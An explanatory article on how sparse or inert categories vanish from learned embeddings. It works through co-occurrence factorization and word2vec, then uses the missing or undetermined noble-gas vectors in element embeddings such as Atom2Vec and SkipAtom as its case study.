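# How inert or sparse categories vanish from representations learned on data

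## How vectors are learned from what occurs together

An embedding is a list of numbers (a vector) that represents an item, such as a word, a chemical element, or a person or place in a database. A learning algorithm computes the numbers from data, most often from records of which items occur together, and items with similar records end up with similar vectors. A large language model first converts each piece of its input text into such a vector.

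The procedure learns from records, and some categories appear in very few. A sparse category is one with few examples in the data. An inert category is sparse because it combines or interacts with so little that more data of the same kind would still contain few examples of it. The noble gases are inert in this sense because they form hardly any compounds. Sparse and inert categories can disappear from a learned representation in several ways that look alike but have different causes.

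### Items and their contexts

The idea behind embeddings comes from linguistics. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, trace it to Joos, Harris and Firth, linguists of the 1950s who noticed that synonyms such as "oculist" and "eye-doctor" turn up near the same words, "eye" and "examined" among them. The general claim, that words in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings, goes by the name of the distributional hypothesis. The textbook illustrates it with "ongchoi", a borrowing from Cantonese. Someone who has never met the word, but reads of ongchoi sauteed with garlic, ongchoi over rice and ongchoi leaves in salty sauces, can guess that it is a leafy green, because spinach, chard and collard greens occur beside the same words. (It is water spinach.)

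A co-occurrence table has a row for each item, a column for each context, and in each cell the number of times the two appeared together. To fill one in for words, a program goes through a large body of text and counts the four words on either side of each occurrence of a word. In Wikipedia, "cherry" occurs 442 times near "pie", 8 times near "data" and twice near "computer". "Digital" occurs 5 times near "pie", 1,683 times near "data" and 1,670 times near "computer", and the counts for "information", in the same order, are 5, 3,982 and 3,325.

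Each row is already a vector. The usual measure of similarity between two rows is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the rows point the same way and 0 when they have no context in common. On these counts, "information" has a cosine of 0.996 with "digital" and 0.018 with "cherry". Frequent words have larger counts and so longer vectors, but the cosine divides out length, so a rare word can be compared with a common one.

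Contexts can be things other than words. In a table of chemical compounds, an element's contexts can be the other elements it combines with.

### Two families of method

A row of this kind is as long as the vocabulary, often 10,000 to 50,000 entries, and nearly all of them are zero. Practical embeddings have 50 to 1,000 numbers, none of which has a clear meaning by itself. Two families of methods produce these embeddings.

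The older approach factorizes the table. It splits the table into independent patterns, ranks the patterns by strength, keeps the strongest, and describes each item by its share in the patterns that remain. The cells may hold raw counts or a score that someone has computed from them. A common score is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word *w* and a context *c* occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

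PMI(*w*, *c*) = log [ P(*w*, *c*) / (P(*w*) × P(*c*)) ]

The score is positive for pairs that occur together more often than expected by chance. For a pair that never occurs together, the score is the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity, so practitioners commonly enter 0 in the cell instead.

The other family of methods predicts contexts without building the table. The best-known example, the software package word2vec, gives every word a random vector and then works through the text. When it reaches "apricot jam", it moves the vector for "apricot" closer to the one for "jam" and further from those of a few randomly drawn words, such as "matrix" and "Tolstoy". Each move is a step of gradient descent, the standard method of changing a model's numbers slightly in the direction that most reduces its error.

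Word2vec is closely related to methods that factorize a table of association scores. In *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, Levy and Goldberg show that if the vectors have enough dimensions, word2vec's training objective is best met when the dot product of a word's vector and a context's vector equals PMI(*w*, *c*) − log *k*, where *k* is the number of random words drawn for each real pair. Word2vec therefore factorizes a table of these scores without ever constructing it. With fewer dimensions the match cannot be exact, and the two methods weight the errors differently. Word2vec gives more weight to errors on frequent pairs than on rare ones, while plain factorization weights every cell equally, including the empty ones.

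Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, showed that under simplifying assumptions, a language model that learns to predict the next word also factorizes a table of which words ever follow which contexts. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, examined families of related words such as the names of organisms. The strongest patterns in word2vec's vectors separate broad groups, such as plants and animals, and weaker ones separate narrower groups, such as birds and fish. Vectors with fewer dimensions capture only the stronger patterns. Nava and Wyart observed much the same arrangement in Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, but their proofs cover only word embeddings, so the theory does not yet explain the similarity.

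A pattern's strength also determines how early it is learned. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, solved the equations for a simple network that learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose by gradient descent. The time the network needs to learn a pattern is roughly inversely proportional to the pattern's strength, so it separates animals from plants before it separates the canary from the salmon. When the cells hold raw counts, a sparse category usually contributes only weak patterns, which the network learns last.

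### A six-item example

In a table small enough to work through by hand, items A and B each occur 10 times with context 1 and 10 times with context 2. Items C and D each occur 5 times with context 3 and 5 times with context 4. Item E occurs twice, both times with context 5, and item F occurs once, with context 6.

| Item | Context 1 | Context 2 | Context 3 | Context 4 | Context 5 | Context 6 | Row sum |
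|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A and B have the same row, as perfect synonyms would, and so do C and D. The table alone gives no basis for separating A from B or C from D. E and F each occur in a context that no other item shares, so each of their rows has a cosine of 0 with every other row. In the full table, E and F are therefore as distinct as two items can be. But they account for only 3 of the 63 counts, and whether short vectors preserve the distinction depends on how many patterns the factorization keeps.

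It also depends on what the cells contain. A and context 1 occur together about 1.6 times as often as chance predicts, E and context 5 about 32 times as often, and F and context 6 exactly 63 times as often. If the cells contain PMI, a single occurrence of F produces the strongest association in the table. PMI-based methods are known to exaggerate rare words in this way, as Levy and Goldberg mention, while raw counts favor common words.

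### Rare, under-sampled and inert

A low row sum can mean different things. Suppose a seventh item, G, occurs once with context 1 and once with context 2. Its row sum is 2, the same as E's, but its row points in exactly the same direction as A's and B's. Two observations are enough to place G because the many observations of A and B have already shown what contexts 1 and 2 have in common. The word "ongchoi" can be placed from few observations for the same reason.

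*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) shows how much shared contexts can help. Word embeddings normally arrange the twelve months in a circle. The researchers took a Wikipedia co-occurrence table for 25,000 words, blanked every cell that paired two months, and computed 1,000-dimensional vectors from the rest. The months still formed a circle in the right order (the analysis left out "May"), because seasonal words such as "ski" and "hurricane" supplied the missing information. The circle did not reappear when the only other words in the table were the numbers from "one" to "seventeen". But months are common words, and the experiment removed only 144 cells from a very large table. Item E has one context and shares it with no other item, so no other row could make up for a gap in its own.

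The rest of the row for items like E and F may be empty for either of two reasons, which statisticians distinguish as random and structural zeros. *Incomplete Tables, Separability and Collapsibility* (Andersen, 1994) defines a random zero as an empty cell whose expected count is positive, and a structural zero as one whose expected count is zero. More data would eventually fill only the random zeros. *Zero Cells* (Junker, 2007), a set of lecture notes, gives an example of each. A class of thirty taking a ten-question true/false test leaves random zeros, because it can use at most 30 of the 1,024 possible answer sheets. In a survey of soft drinks, the cell for people who prefer Cola A to Cola A is a structural zero and stays empty however many people answer.

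An under-sampled category has a row full of random zeros, while an inert category's zeros are structural or fall in cells with true rates so low that no realistic amount of data would fill them. Language contains both kinds. Zhao and Thrampoulidis note that words are missing after a given context partly because every sample is finite and partly because many words cannot follow it at all. Neither family of methods distinguishes between the two kinds of zero, and nobody can tell from a single count whether F is a common item sampled badly or an inert item sampled thoroughly. Collecting ten times as much data of the same kind would help, because an under-sampled item would begin to appear in new contexts, while an inert one would mostly just gain a larger count in the column for context 6.

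A structural zero can still stand for things that exist. Junker gives the example of counting a population by two rounds of capture, with 11 individuals caught both times, 34 only in the first round and 43 only in the second. The cell for those caught in neither round is empty by design, but if the two rounds are independent, the other three cells imply that there are about 133 such individuals, a rough estimate with a standard error of about 50. The cell for Cola A against itself has no missing count to estimate. In a table of compounds, helium's row is nearly blank, and most of the blanks are like the cola cell because the compounds do not exist. Helium's density and boiling point are like the uncaught individuals in that they are real but this way of observing cannot record them, so learning them takes another kind of data.

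### Four outcomes

Sparse and inert categories can vanish with four different results, and each calls for its own test and its own remedy.

An item is *excluded* if it has no vector at all. The usual cause is a frequency cut-off. Levy and Goldberg ignored every word that appeared fewer than 100 times in 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia, which left them 189,533 terms. They then had to drop the test questions that contained a missing word, 882 out of 8,000 in one set of word analogies, so the scores could not measure the harm done by the cut-off. Looking an item up in the vocabulary shows whether it was excluded. Two remedies are to lower the cut-off and to build vectors from parts of words. fastText, an extension of word2vec, learns vectors for short strings of letters and adds them up, which gives even an unseen word a vector.

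Lowering the cut-off admits rarer items, but their vectors may be *undetermined*, meaning that their positions come from the starting values or the training procedure and not from data about the items. In a language model, each token (a word or word fragment handled as a unit) has an input vector, and a batch of training text produces no error signal for that vector unless the token occurs in the batch. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (Papadimitriou and Prince, 2025) reports on the 1,000 most frequent words in two models, Pythia 12B and OLMo 7B, sorted into ten groups. By the end of training, only the top 100 words had lost all correlation with their random starting arrangement. The other 900 are still common words, and much rarer tokens have far fewer chances to move. To test for the problem directly, one can train the model twice from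 different random starts and check whether the item ends up at the same distances from other items. (Raw coordinates can't be compared because the whole arrangement can rotate between runs.) The remedy is more data about the item, or a starting position that already contains some information.

Survey reports often group every small religion under "other", which discards differences between the respondents' answers. An item is *merged* when its vector loses such differences and becomes indistinguishable from those of other items, for instance because the method sent them all to zero. Close vectors alone do not show that items have merged. In the example, A and B should have the same vector because their rows are identical, but E and F should not. Comparing distances between the vectors with distances in the original data shows whether items have merged. If the data separate two items and the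 vectors do not, more dimensions or a different weighting of rare pairs may restore the difference.

The remaining possibility is that the category is *undetected*, meaning that the model holds information about it but the tool used to look for it does not show it. A second, independent method can expose the error, such as asking the model a question it could answer only if it had the information. In that case the tool needs repair, and retraining the model on more examples would not help.

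## Noble gases in element vectors learned from compounds

The last column of the periodic table holds the noble gases, including helium, neon, argon, krypton and xenon. Elements in the same column behave alike, and chemists have known the columns for over a century, so the table offers a check on vectors that a program learns from data. Sodium should end up near potassium, and chlorine near bromine. Several research groups have learned such vectors from databases of compounds, and in most columns the elements do end up near each other. The noble gases tend to be missing, or to have positions that the data barely influenced.

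### How Atom2Vec works

*Atom2Vec* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2018) factorizes a co-occurrence table built from chemical formulas in the Materials Project, a public database of inorganic materials. The researchers kept only compounds of two, three or four elements, nearly 90% of about 60,000, and did not use crystal structure or any measured or calculated property.

Each context of an element, called an "environment", records how many atoms of the element a formula contains and what else is in the formula. A compound yields one pair of element and environment for each element it contains. Bismuth selenide, Bi₂Se₃, yields two pairs. Bismuth gets the environment "(2)Se₃", meaning two atoms of bismuth and three of selenium, and selenium gets "(3)Bi₂".

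The resulting table has 85 rows and 54,032 columns, and each cell holds the number of times a symbol and an environment occur together. Eighty rows are for elements, and the other five are for groups of atoms that the method treats as units, such as sulfate (SO₄).

Two elements can be similar without sharing any environment. In the seven compounds that Zhou and colleagues use as an illustration, oxygen occurs only in Bi₂O₃ and sulfur only in Sb₂S₃, so their rows in the table have a cosine similarity of 0. But selenium and tellurium each combine with both bismuth and antimony, which is evidence that the environments "(3)Bi₂" and "(3)Sb₂" are similar and, through them, that oxygen and sulfur are similar too.

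Some elements occur in far more compounds than others, so the next step divides each row by its length:

*x*ᵢⱼ = *X*ᵢⱼ / √(Σⱼ *X*ᵢⱼ²)

Here *X*ᵢⱼ is the count for symbol *i* and environment *j*. Every row now has length 1, so the dot product of two rows is their cosine.

The last step uses singular value decomposition to factorize the table into three matrices, *X* = *UDV*ᵀ. The diagonal of *D* holds the singular values, or the strengths of the patterns, and each row of *U* gives one symbol's share in every pattern. Atom2Vec keeps the *d* largest singular values and multiplies each by its matching column of *U*. Each row of the resulting matrix is a symbol's vector. The published maps use *d* = 20, which leaves out the weaker patterns.

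Zhou and colleagues then grouped the vectors by cosine. The alkali metals, the alkaline earth metals, the oxygen family and the halogens each occupied their own region, and the columns in between formed a larger cluster. They call the result "the rediscovery of the periodic table by AI".

### The filter and the missing column

The rediscovered table has no noble gases, so they are excluded in the sense introduced above. One figure in the paper shows the vectors of 34 main-group elements, all from the first seven main columns, and another shows the remaining 51 symbols. Together, the figures cover all 85 rows.

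The noble gases are probably missing because of a filter that Zhou and colleagues applied before building the table, similar to the frequency cut-offs used for words. They counted how often each symbol appeared and kept only those with more than 1% of the most common symbol's count. They explain that rare symbols "contribute very limited information" and could impair the learning because of their high variance. The paper does not name the symbols that the filter dropped, so it is an inference that the noble gases were among them. Even without a filter, an element that occurred in none of the selected compounds would have had no row, and the normalization formula would have divided zero by zero.

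Actinium, protactinium, neptunium and plutonium are missing too. These radioactive metals form compounds readily, but databases contain few of those compounds, mainly because the metals are scarce and dangerous to work with. If the filter removed them, it treated under-sampled elements the same way as inert ones.

The stated reason for the filter is good, and the normalization strengthens it. An element known from a single compound has a row with a single 1. A second compound in a different environment would change that to two entries of about 0.71 and turn the row by 45 degrees, while one more oxide would hardly affect the row for oxygen. Yet both rows have length 1, so the decomposition gives the single compound as much weight as all the compounds of oxygen together.

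Keeping such a row could also mislead. If the only xenon compound in the data were xenon difluoride, XeF₂, xenon's one environment would be "(1)F₂", which calcium also has, from CaF₂. Xenon's row would then resemble those of metals that form difluorides, and nothing in it would show that xenon rarely forms compounds.

Zhou and colleagues write that the learned descriptions can in principle be complete and universal if the dataset is "sufficiently large and representative". That seems right for an under-sampled element such as neptunium, but an inert element hardly appears even in a large and representative set of compounds.

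The Atom2Vec tests could not measure the effect of excluding elements. In the main test, a small neural network predicted the formation energy of crystals with the formula ABC₂D₆, which is the energy taken up or released when the compound forms from its elements. With Atom2Vec vectors, the average error was as low as 0.15 electronvolts per atom. But the network's input was four element vectors joined end to end, so it could not be tested on crystals containing an excluded element, which has no vector. Levy and Goldberg's word analogies likewise could not test excluded words.

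### SkipAtom and the krypton outlier

SkipAtom learns by prediction, as word2vec does. For *Distributed Representations of Atoms and Materials for Machine Learning*, Antunes, Grau-Crespo and Butler (2021) downloaded 126,335 crystal structures from the Materials Project and used a geometric rule to identify neighboring atoms in each, which gave about 15.4 million pairs. Given the first element of a pair, a network with one hidden layer assigns each of 86 elements a probability of being the second. The weights from an element to the hidden layer become its vector.

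Helium, neon and argon have no SkipAtom vector. Onwuli, Hegde and colleagues (2023), in *Element similarity in high-dimensional materials representations*, noticed the gap when they compared seven sets of element vectors, and had to analyze SkipAtom with 80 elements where the other sets had 83. Antunes and colleagues do not explain it. Probably no structure in their data supplied a pair with any of the three. (Their own diagram of what an element vector looks like uses helium as one of its examples.)

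Krypton and xenon do have vectors, but unusual ones. Onwuli and colleagues drew maps in which the color of each cell shows the distance between two elements. Krypton and xenon appear as stripes on the SkipAtom map because they are far from nearly every other element. When the researchers reduced the vectors to two dimensions, the "anomalous Kr vector" pushed all the other elements close together. After they removed the two gases and redrew the maps, the scale of the distances shrank by about half.

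A vector can end up far from the others for reasons unrelated to inertness, so the stripes alone don't show that the vectors capture it. The distances are consistent with chemistry, since noble gases are unlike other elements and two of them are far from the rest. Onwuli and colleagues also remark that krypton and xenon are very different from the neighboring halogens and alkali metals.

One such reason lies in how SkipAtom computes probabilities. Write *v*ₐ for the vector of the input element *a*, and *w*ᵦ for a second set of weights that the network keeps for each possible neighbor *b*. The probability of *b* is

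*p*(*b* | *a*) = exp(*w*ᵦ · *v*ₐ) / Σ꜀ exp(*w*꜀ · *v*ₐ)

The softmax function turns scores for all the options into probabilities that sum to one. Training raises the probability of the neighbor that occurred. An element with many kinds of neighbors reaches a balance, since raising one probability lowers the rest. But if krypton's only neighbor in the data is fluorine, the error keeps falling as krypton's vector grows longer in the direction that favors fluorine, so no finite length is best.

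The optimizer can add to the effect. Antunes and colleagues used Adam, a form of gradient descent that divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. A parameter that rarely receives a gradient can therefore take steps as large as one that receives them constantly, or larger, and a few similar examples might be enough to move a vector far. This is only a possible explanation for krypton, since neither group of researchers traced the cause, but a vector that moved this way would encode that krypton appears next to fluorine.

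The same formula implies that every pair without krypton as the second element slightly lowers krypton's score by changing krypton's *w*. Krypton's *v* changes only when krypton is the input. SkipAtom's published vectors are the *v*s, so most of the evidence that krypton is rarely a neighbor is in weights that nobody uses after training. Even those weights can't be used to tell an inert element from an under-sampled one, because both are rare in the data.

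An untrained vector can also produce a stripe. As a control, Onwuli and colleagues gave each element a vector of 200 random numbers from the standard normal distribution. Two such vectors are typically √(2 × 200) = 20 apart. If training pulls most elements into clusters but leaves one near its random starting point, that element will be about equally far from all the others and will appear as a stripe. The noble gases also form stripes in maps of vectors that people built from tables of physical properties. Those stripes reflect real differences, so a stripe alone is not enough to identify its cause.

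If a method had learned inertness as a shared trait, the noble gases should be near one another as well as far from other elements. *Learning representations of molecules and materials with atomistic neural networks* (Schütt, Tkatchenko and Müller, 2018) describes SchNet, a network that learned vectors for 89 elements while being trained to predict formation energies from crystal structures in the Materials Project. In a two-dimensional map of these vectors, elements in main columns one to seven of the periodic table tend to form clusters, while the noble gases are "more scattered". Random starting values would produce that kind of scatter. The evidence is weak, though, because a two-dimensional map does not fully preserve the distances between vectors, and the chapter does not report how many noble-gas structures were in the training data.

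Antunes and colleagues write that rare elements receive fewer updates and so get poorer vectors. They offer an optional correction called induction, which finds the five elements most similar to the rare one in column, row and electronegativity (how strongly an atom attracts shared electrons) and adds a weighted sum of their vectors to its own. The weights fall off quickly and total only about 0.3, so the correction barely changes the rare element's vector if that vector is unusually long.

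### Counting the examples

In *How many dimensions does chemical identity need?* (November 2026), Rignanese used Alexandria, a database of several million calculated crystal structures, to find out how many numbers per element a model needs to predict formation energies. Four learned numbers captured most of what the models could use, and eight to twelve captured nearly all of it. The study covers 86 elements and includes only two noble gases, krypton and xenon.

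The smaller training sets came from a pool of 120,000 structures. Xenon occurs in four of these structures and krypton in none, while ytterbium, the next rarest element, occurs in 232. A separate sample of one million structures contained ten with xenon and four with krypton. Rignanese concludes that the data do not determine the two gases' vectors in the spaces learned from structures.

Increasing the number of structures more than eightfold added six with xenon and four with krypton. At the larger sample's rates, all 4.8 million structures available for training would contain roughly 50 with xenon and 20 with krypton, far fewer than the 232 or more that every other element has in the pool of 120,000. If xenon and krypton were merely under-sampled, their counts would have caught up by then.

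These counts also make the inference about Atom2Vec more plausible. Each structure in the pool contains at least one of 86 elements, so the most common element must occur in at least 1,396 structures, and 1% of that is about 14. Xenon occurs in four, so it would fail Atom2Vec's filter here. This is only supporting evidence, because Alexandria is not the database that Zhou and colleagues used.

Rignanese leaves krypton and xenon out of the maps of the space learned from structures, and out of every comparison that involves such a space, except for one score. If they were included, krypton would have nearest neighbors like any other element, and a reader could mistake those neighbors for a chemical finding. Measures of how closely two learned spaces agree would also mix 84 positions determined by the data with two that were not.

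The exception is a score called family purity, which is the share of an element's five nearest neighbors that belong to its chemical family, such as the halogens, averaged over all 86 elements. Leaving out krypton and xenon raises every purity by 0.01 to 0.03 without changing which spaces score highest. This rise is weak evidence of where the two gases are, because they are the only noble gases in the set. Even in a perfect space, at most one of the five neighbors of each could match, so dropping them lifts the average.

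Purity can also depend heavily on how the vectors are scaled. SkipAtom's vectors have a purity of 0.71 as published, but when Rignanese standardized them, giving every dimension the same average and spread, it fell to 0.22, close to the 0.20 for random neighbors. Onwuli and colleagues standardized all their vectors before drawing the distance maps, so standardization may account for some of what those maps show for SkipAtom.

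### What sets a position when no example does

Krypton still has coordinates in the learned space, and they have to come from somewhere. Rignanese's model describes the surroundings of an atom with one channel per element, and a matrix *U* compresses the 86 channels to a few. In simplified form, compressed channel *k* is

*c̃*ₖ = Σₐ *U*ₐₖ *c*ₐ

where *c*ₐ describes the atoms of element *a* nearby, and row *a* of *U* is that element's vector. Training changes *U*ₐₖ in proportion to *c*ₐ. In a dataset without krypton, *c* for krypton is zero in every structure, so no prediction depends on its row and no error can correct it. The row stays where it started, except for side effects of the procedure. One of these is a requirement that the columns of *U* keep unit length and remain at right angles to each other, which can rescale or mix krypton's coordinates when those of other elements change.

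In the linear version of the model, *U* begins as random numbers, so krypton's position is mostly left over from the random draw. The neural-network version starts from a matrix based on how often one element replaces another in known crystals. Krypton's position then comes from an older dataset, which probably also has little data on an element with so few compounds. That position may look chemically sensible, but the training structures provide no evidence for it.

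The starting matrix affects more than the rare elements. When Rignanese replaced it with random numbers, using 10,000 training structures and four numbers per element, the average error rose from 75 to 119 meV per atom. More data can make up for a bad start for common elements, but not for an element that has no examples.

Comparing two training runs can reveal undetermined vectors only if the runs have different starting positions as well as different random seeds. Two of Rignanese's network runs with different seeds learned almost the same space, with an overlap of at least 0.99 on a scale where 1 means identical. But both began from the same substitution matrix, and Rignanese warns that their agreement is therefore not independent evidence. Krypton's vector could match perfectly in both runs because neither run had moved it.

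Regularization can also fix a value that the data leave open. This term covers devices that keep a model's numbers small or simple so that it does not fit accidents of the training set. A common one, ridge regression, adds a penalty proportional to the square of each weight, and Rignanese's linear model uses it. For a single weight *w* that multiplies an input *x* to predict *y*, the best value under a penalty of strength *λ* is

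*w* = Σ*xy* / (Σ*x*² + *λ*)

As an invented example, suppose that *λ* is 1, that *x* is 0.25 in every structure containing the element, and that *y* = *w*\**x* exactly, where *w*\* is the true weight. With 232 examples, Σ*x*² is 14.5 and the fitted weight is 94% of the true one. With four examples, Σ*x*² is 0.25 and the fitted weight is 20% of the true one. With no examples, the fitted weight is zero regardless of *w*\*.

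So the change from determined to undetermined is gradual, and xenon, with four structures, is close to undetermined. The formula also shows that undetermined elements stay distinct if they keep different random starting values, but merge if a penalty sends all their values to zero.

### Why the average error misses the problem

Researchers usually judge element vectors by how well a model that uses them predicts some property of compounds it has not seen. Rignanese's test set for the 86 elements contains 30,000 structures. If xenon and krypton are as rare there as in the training pool, about one structure would contain xenon and probably none would contain krypton. With eight numbers per element and 100,000 training structures, the network's average error is 36 meV per atom. An error of 1,000 meV per atom on the one xenon structure would raise that average by only about 0.03 meV. This increase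 would go unnoticed because the average varies by up to 1.3 meV between runs with different random seeds.

Antunes and colleagues went further and replaced all the learned vectors with random ones of 200 numbers. On a set of 275,424 compounds, the error in formation energy rose from 0.0408 to 0.0417 electronvolts per atom, or about 2%. For the ABC₂D₆ crystals it rose from 0.1089 to 0.1158, or about 6%. Random vectors do this well because each element still has a distinct vector, and the network can learn from its training compounds what each one stands for. With only 30 numbers, random vectors raised the error on the same crystals by 44%. A good score therefore does not show that a common element's vector contains any chemistry. For krypton, the network has no training compounds to make up for a meaningless vector, and the test has no krypton compounds that would reveal the failure.

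Other tasks depend more on the vectors themselves. Onwuli and colleagues predicted the crystal structure of a two-element compound by swapping one element for a similar one and copying the structure of the resulting known compound. The predictions were correct in 58% of cases with random vectors and 68% with SkipAtom's. The 100 test compounds were mostly of types such as oxides, halides and nitrides, and none contained a noble gas, so this test could not have detected a bad krypton vector either.

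Splitting the error by type of compound helps when the test set contains the type in question. Rignanese split it this way and found that going from 8 to 16 numbers per element left the error for purely metallic compounds at 25 meV per atom, but raised the error for compounds made only of nonmetals from 71 to 86 meV per atom. The test set held just 225 of these nonmetal compounds, so their extra error added only about 0.1 meV per atom to the overall average. Those 225 compounds are enough to measure the error for their type, but the expected number of xenon compounds is one, which is too few, and there may be no krypton compounds at all.

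## Recovering noble gases from text, property tables and simulation

Databases of compounds contain almost nothing about krypton, but handbooks list its boiling point, researchers mention it in papers, and a computer can calculate the forces on a krypton atom in any surroundings. Each of these sources can supply a vector to represent krypton, and the vectors capture different information about it.

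### Tables of measured properties

The simplest vector is a row from a table of properties. Magpie, one such table, describes each element by 22 numbers, including its atomic number, its radius and its row in the periodic table. The vectors are not learned from data, so an element gets one however few compounds it forms, and elements with similar properties are close together.

Some columns in property tables depend on compounds. Linus Pauling derived his electronegativity scale from bond energies, and standard tables give no value for helium, neon or argon. Anyone using that column has to leave these elements out or make up a number.

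Filling in missing properties with column averages can give chemically different elements identical vectors. This happened to actinium, protactinium, neptunium and plutonium when Rignanese used the Oliynyk table of 44 properties, which has no entries for them. These four radioactive metals are also missing from Atom2Vec. Krypton and xenon do have entries in the Oliynyk table, because a gas that forms few compounds can still be easy to measure.

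### What people write about noble gases

In *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*, Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues (2019) trained word2vec on about 3.3 million abstracts published between 1922 and 2018. The resulting model, mat2vec, represents each of roughly 500,000 words as a vector of 200 numbers. Helium has a vector in mat2vec, though not in SkipAtom, and it appears on a map of 100 element names in a blog post with the same title as the paper. The positions of the elements on such a map broadly reflect the periodic table.

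Vectors learned from text reflect how people write about a substance. Materials scientists often mention argon because they fill furnaces with it to keep oxygen away from hot samples. Argon's vector might therefore end up near those of nitrogen and vacuum, which are used for the same purpose, even though nitrogen forms many compounds. Such a vector would reflect inertness only indirectly, through the uses that inertness makes possible.

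This explanation is plausible but untested. Tshitoyan and colleagues do not discuss the noble gases in their main text. Li, Lai and colleagues (2025) provide some indirect evidence in *Element2Vec*, which uses Wikipedia pages instead of abstracts. They turned each element's page into a vector with Gemini Embedding, a Google model that converts text to numbers. In a second version, a language model first sorted the page's sentences into eight topics, including chemistry and applications, and each topic got its own vector.

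The published word counts cover eight elements and four versions of the sorted text. Helium has more words on applications than on chemistry in three of the four versions, while bromine always has at least twice as many on chemistry. These counts fit the explanation, but argon, the standard protective gas, has more words on chemistry in three of the four. The counts also come from an encyclopedia, which probably contains more about an element's chemistry than an abstract that mentions the element in passing. A better test would compare argon's neighbors in the chemistry vectors with its neighbors in the applications vectors, but Li and colleagues did not report this comparison.

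They did test whether the whole-page vectors contain information about size. The van der Waals radius measures how close two atoms can come without bonding, so it applies to noble gases too. The model predicted 1.42 ångströms for helium (accepted value 1.40) and 1.78 for argon (accepted value 1.88). The helium result is more informative, because guessing 1.98, the average radius of the eight elements listed, would have missed helium by 0.58 but argon by only 0.10, the same as the model's error. However, Wikipedia's element pages usually state this radius, so the vectors may simply contain the answer.

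A model trained on text learns about an element from mentions instead of compounds, but some elements have few of either. In *Semantic Embeddings of Chemical Elements for Enhanced Materials Inference and Discovery*, Jia, Xian and colleagues (2025) trained a language model called ElementBERT on 1.29 million abstracts about alloys. It can produce a vector for any element symbol, but they warn that the vectors of rarely mentioned elements are less reliable. Their alloy datasets contain only 10 or 11 elements each, so their tests could not show how much less reliable those vectors are.

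### The price in accuracy

Rignanese compared fifteen published sets of element vectors with a space learned directly from formation energies. Rignanese reduced each published set to its few strongest patterns, chosen without using the energies, and then trained the same linear model on 100,000 structures. The table gives the average error in meV per atom for some of the sets.

| Vectors | Source | Four numbers per element | Eight numbers per element |
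|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | 345 | 287 |
| MatSciBERT | Scientific text | 287 | 217 |
| mat2vec | Scientific text | 216 | 153 |
| MatScholar | Scientific text | 216 | 151 |
| SkipAtom | Crystal structures | 206 | 136 |
| Magpie | Property table | 172 | 126 |
| XenonPy | Property table | 159 | 112 |
| CGNF | Crystal structures | 148 | 110 |
| Learned space | Formation energies | 84 | 64 |

The three sets from text have the largest errors apart from the random vectors, partly because they are reduced to four numbers. It takes 37 patterns to account for 90% of the variation in mat2vec, and the strongest ones mostly describe differences that don't affect formation energies. Mat2vec's top four patterns capture 0.36 of the learned four-number space, where 1 means all of it, while XenonPy's top four capture 0.70.

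Text vectors do much better at full length. Antunes and colleagues tested all 200 of mat2vec's numbers on the ABC₂D₆ crystals and found an error of 0.1126 electronvolts per atom, close to SkipAtom's 0.1089. But random vectors of that length came close too. Random vectors fail badly with only four numbers per element, so the four-number test is better evidence of what the strongest patterns contain.

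Neither test provides much evidence about noble gases. Krypton's position in mat2vec can come from what people have written about it, while the data do not determine its position in the learned space. The averages do not show this difference because Rignanese's test structures probably include almost no xenon or krypton. Formation energy is also a property of compounds, so it is a poor measure of what a vector contains about an element that forms almost none.

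### Newly computed structures

Simulation can add examples of the kind that compound databases lack. MatterSim, a Microsoft model, predicts the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them. To train it, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024) assembled about 17 million structures, each with energies and forces from quantum-mechanical calculations.

Yang and colleagues compared this collection with two standard datasets, MPtrj and Alexandria, by drawing a million structures from each. The comparison needed 1,000 to 1,500 atoms of every element from the older datasets, which had barely enough noble-gas atoms. In Alexandria, some pairs involving noble gases never occurred within 5 ångströms of each other, while the new collection contains almost every pair of elements. They estimate that it holds two to three times as many distinct atomic surroundings per element on average, and at least ten times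 as many for some elements, especially noble gases. The last figure is rough because so few noble-gas atoms were available for comparison.

Many of the new structures came from simulations that heated materials to 5,000 kelvin at pressures of up to 1,000 gigapascals, about ten million times atmospheric pressure. To choose which structures to calculate in full, the researchers trained five copies of the model from different random starts and looked for structures on which the copies' predictions differed. This is much like the earlier test for undetermined vectors, but here the results also guided the collection of new data.

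Simulations can provide data on pairs of elements that never combine. A table of compounds has an empty cell for such a pair, but a simulation can place the two atoms side by side and calculate their energy and the forces that push them apart.

One of the MatterSim test sets starts from 50 boxes, each with 20 atoms of randomly chosen elements. If each of the 89 elements the model covers was equally likely to be chosen, about three-quarters of the boxes would contain a noble gas. MatterSim's average energy error on this set was 0.14 or 0.22 electronvolts per atom, depending on the version, while two earlier models had errors of 0.51 and 0.54. Unlike the averages in the tests described so far, this one therefore probably includes noble gases, but Yang and colleagues do not report the error for noble gases separately.

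The calculations use a standard approximation, PBE, that largely leaves out the weak long-range attraction between atoms. This matters for noble gases in particular, because that attraction holds solid krypton together. Running more calculations of the same kind would not fix this.

### Vectors borrowed from similar elements

SkipAtom's induction step, described earlier, needs no new data because it borrows from the five elements most similar to a rare one. It measures similarity by the angle between triples of column number, row number and electronegativity. Using Pauling electronegativities, krypton's triple is (18, 4, 3.0), and its five nearest elements work out to be bromine, selenium, phosphorus, silicon and sulfur. All five readily form compounds, and they do not include xenon, the only other noble gas in SkipAtom. Silicon is included despite being four columns away because the angle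 depends only on the proportions between the three numbers.

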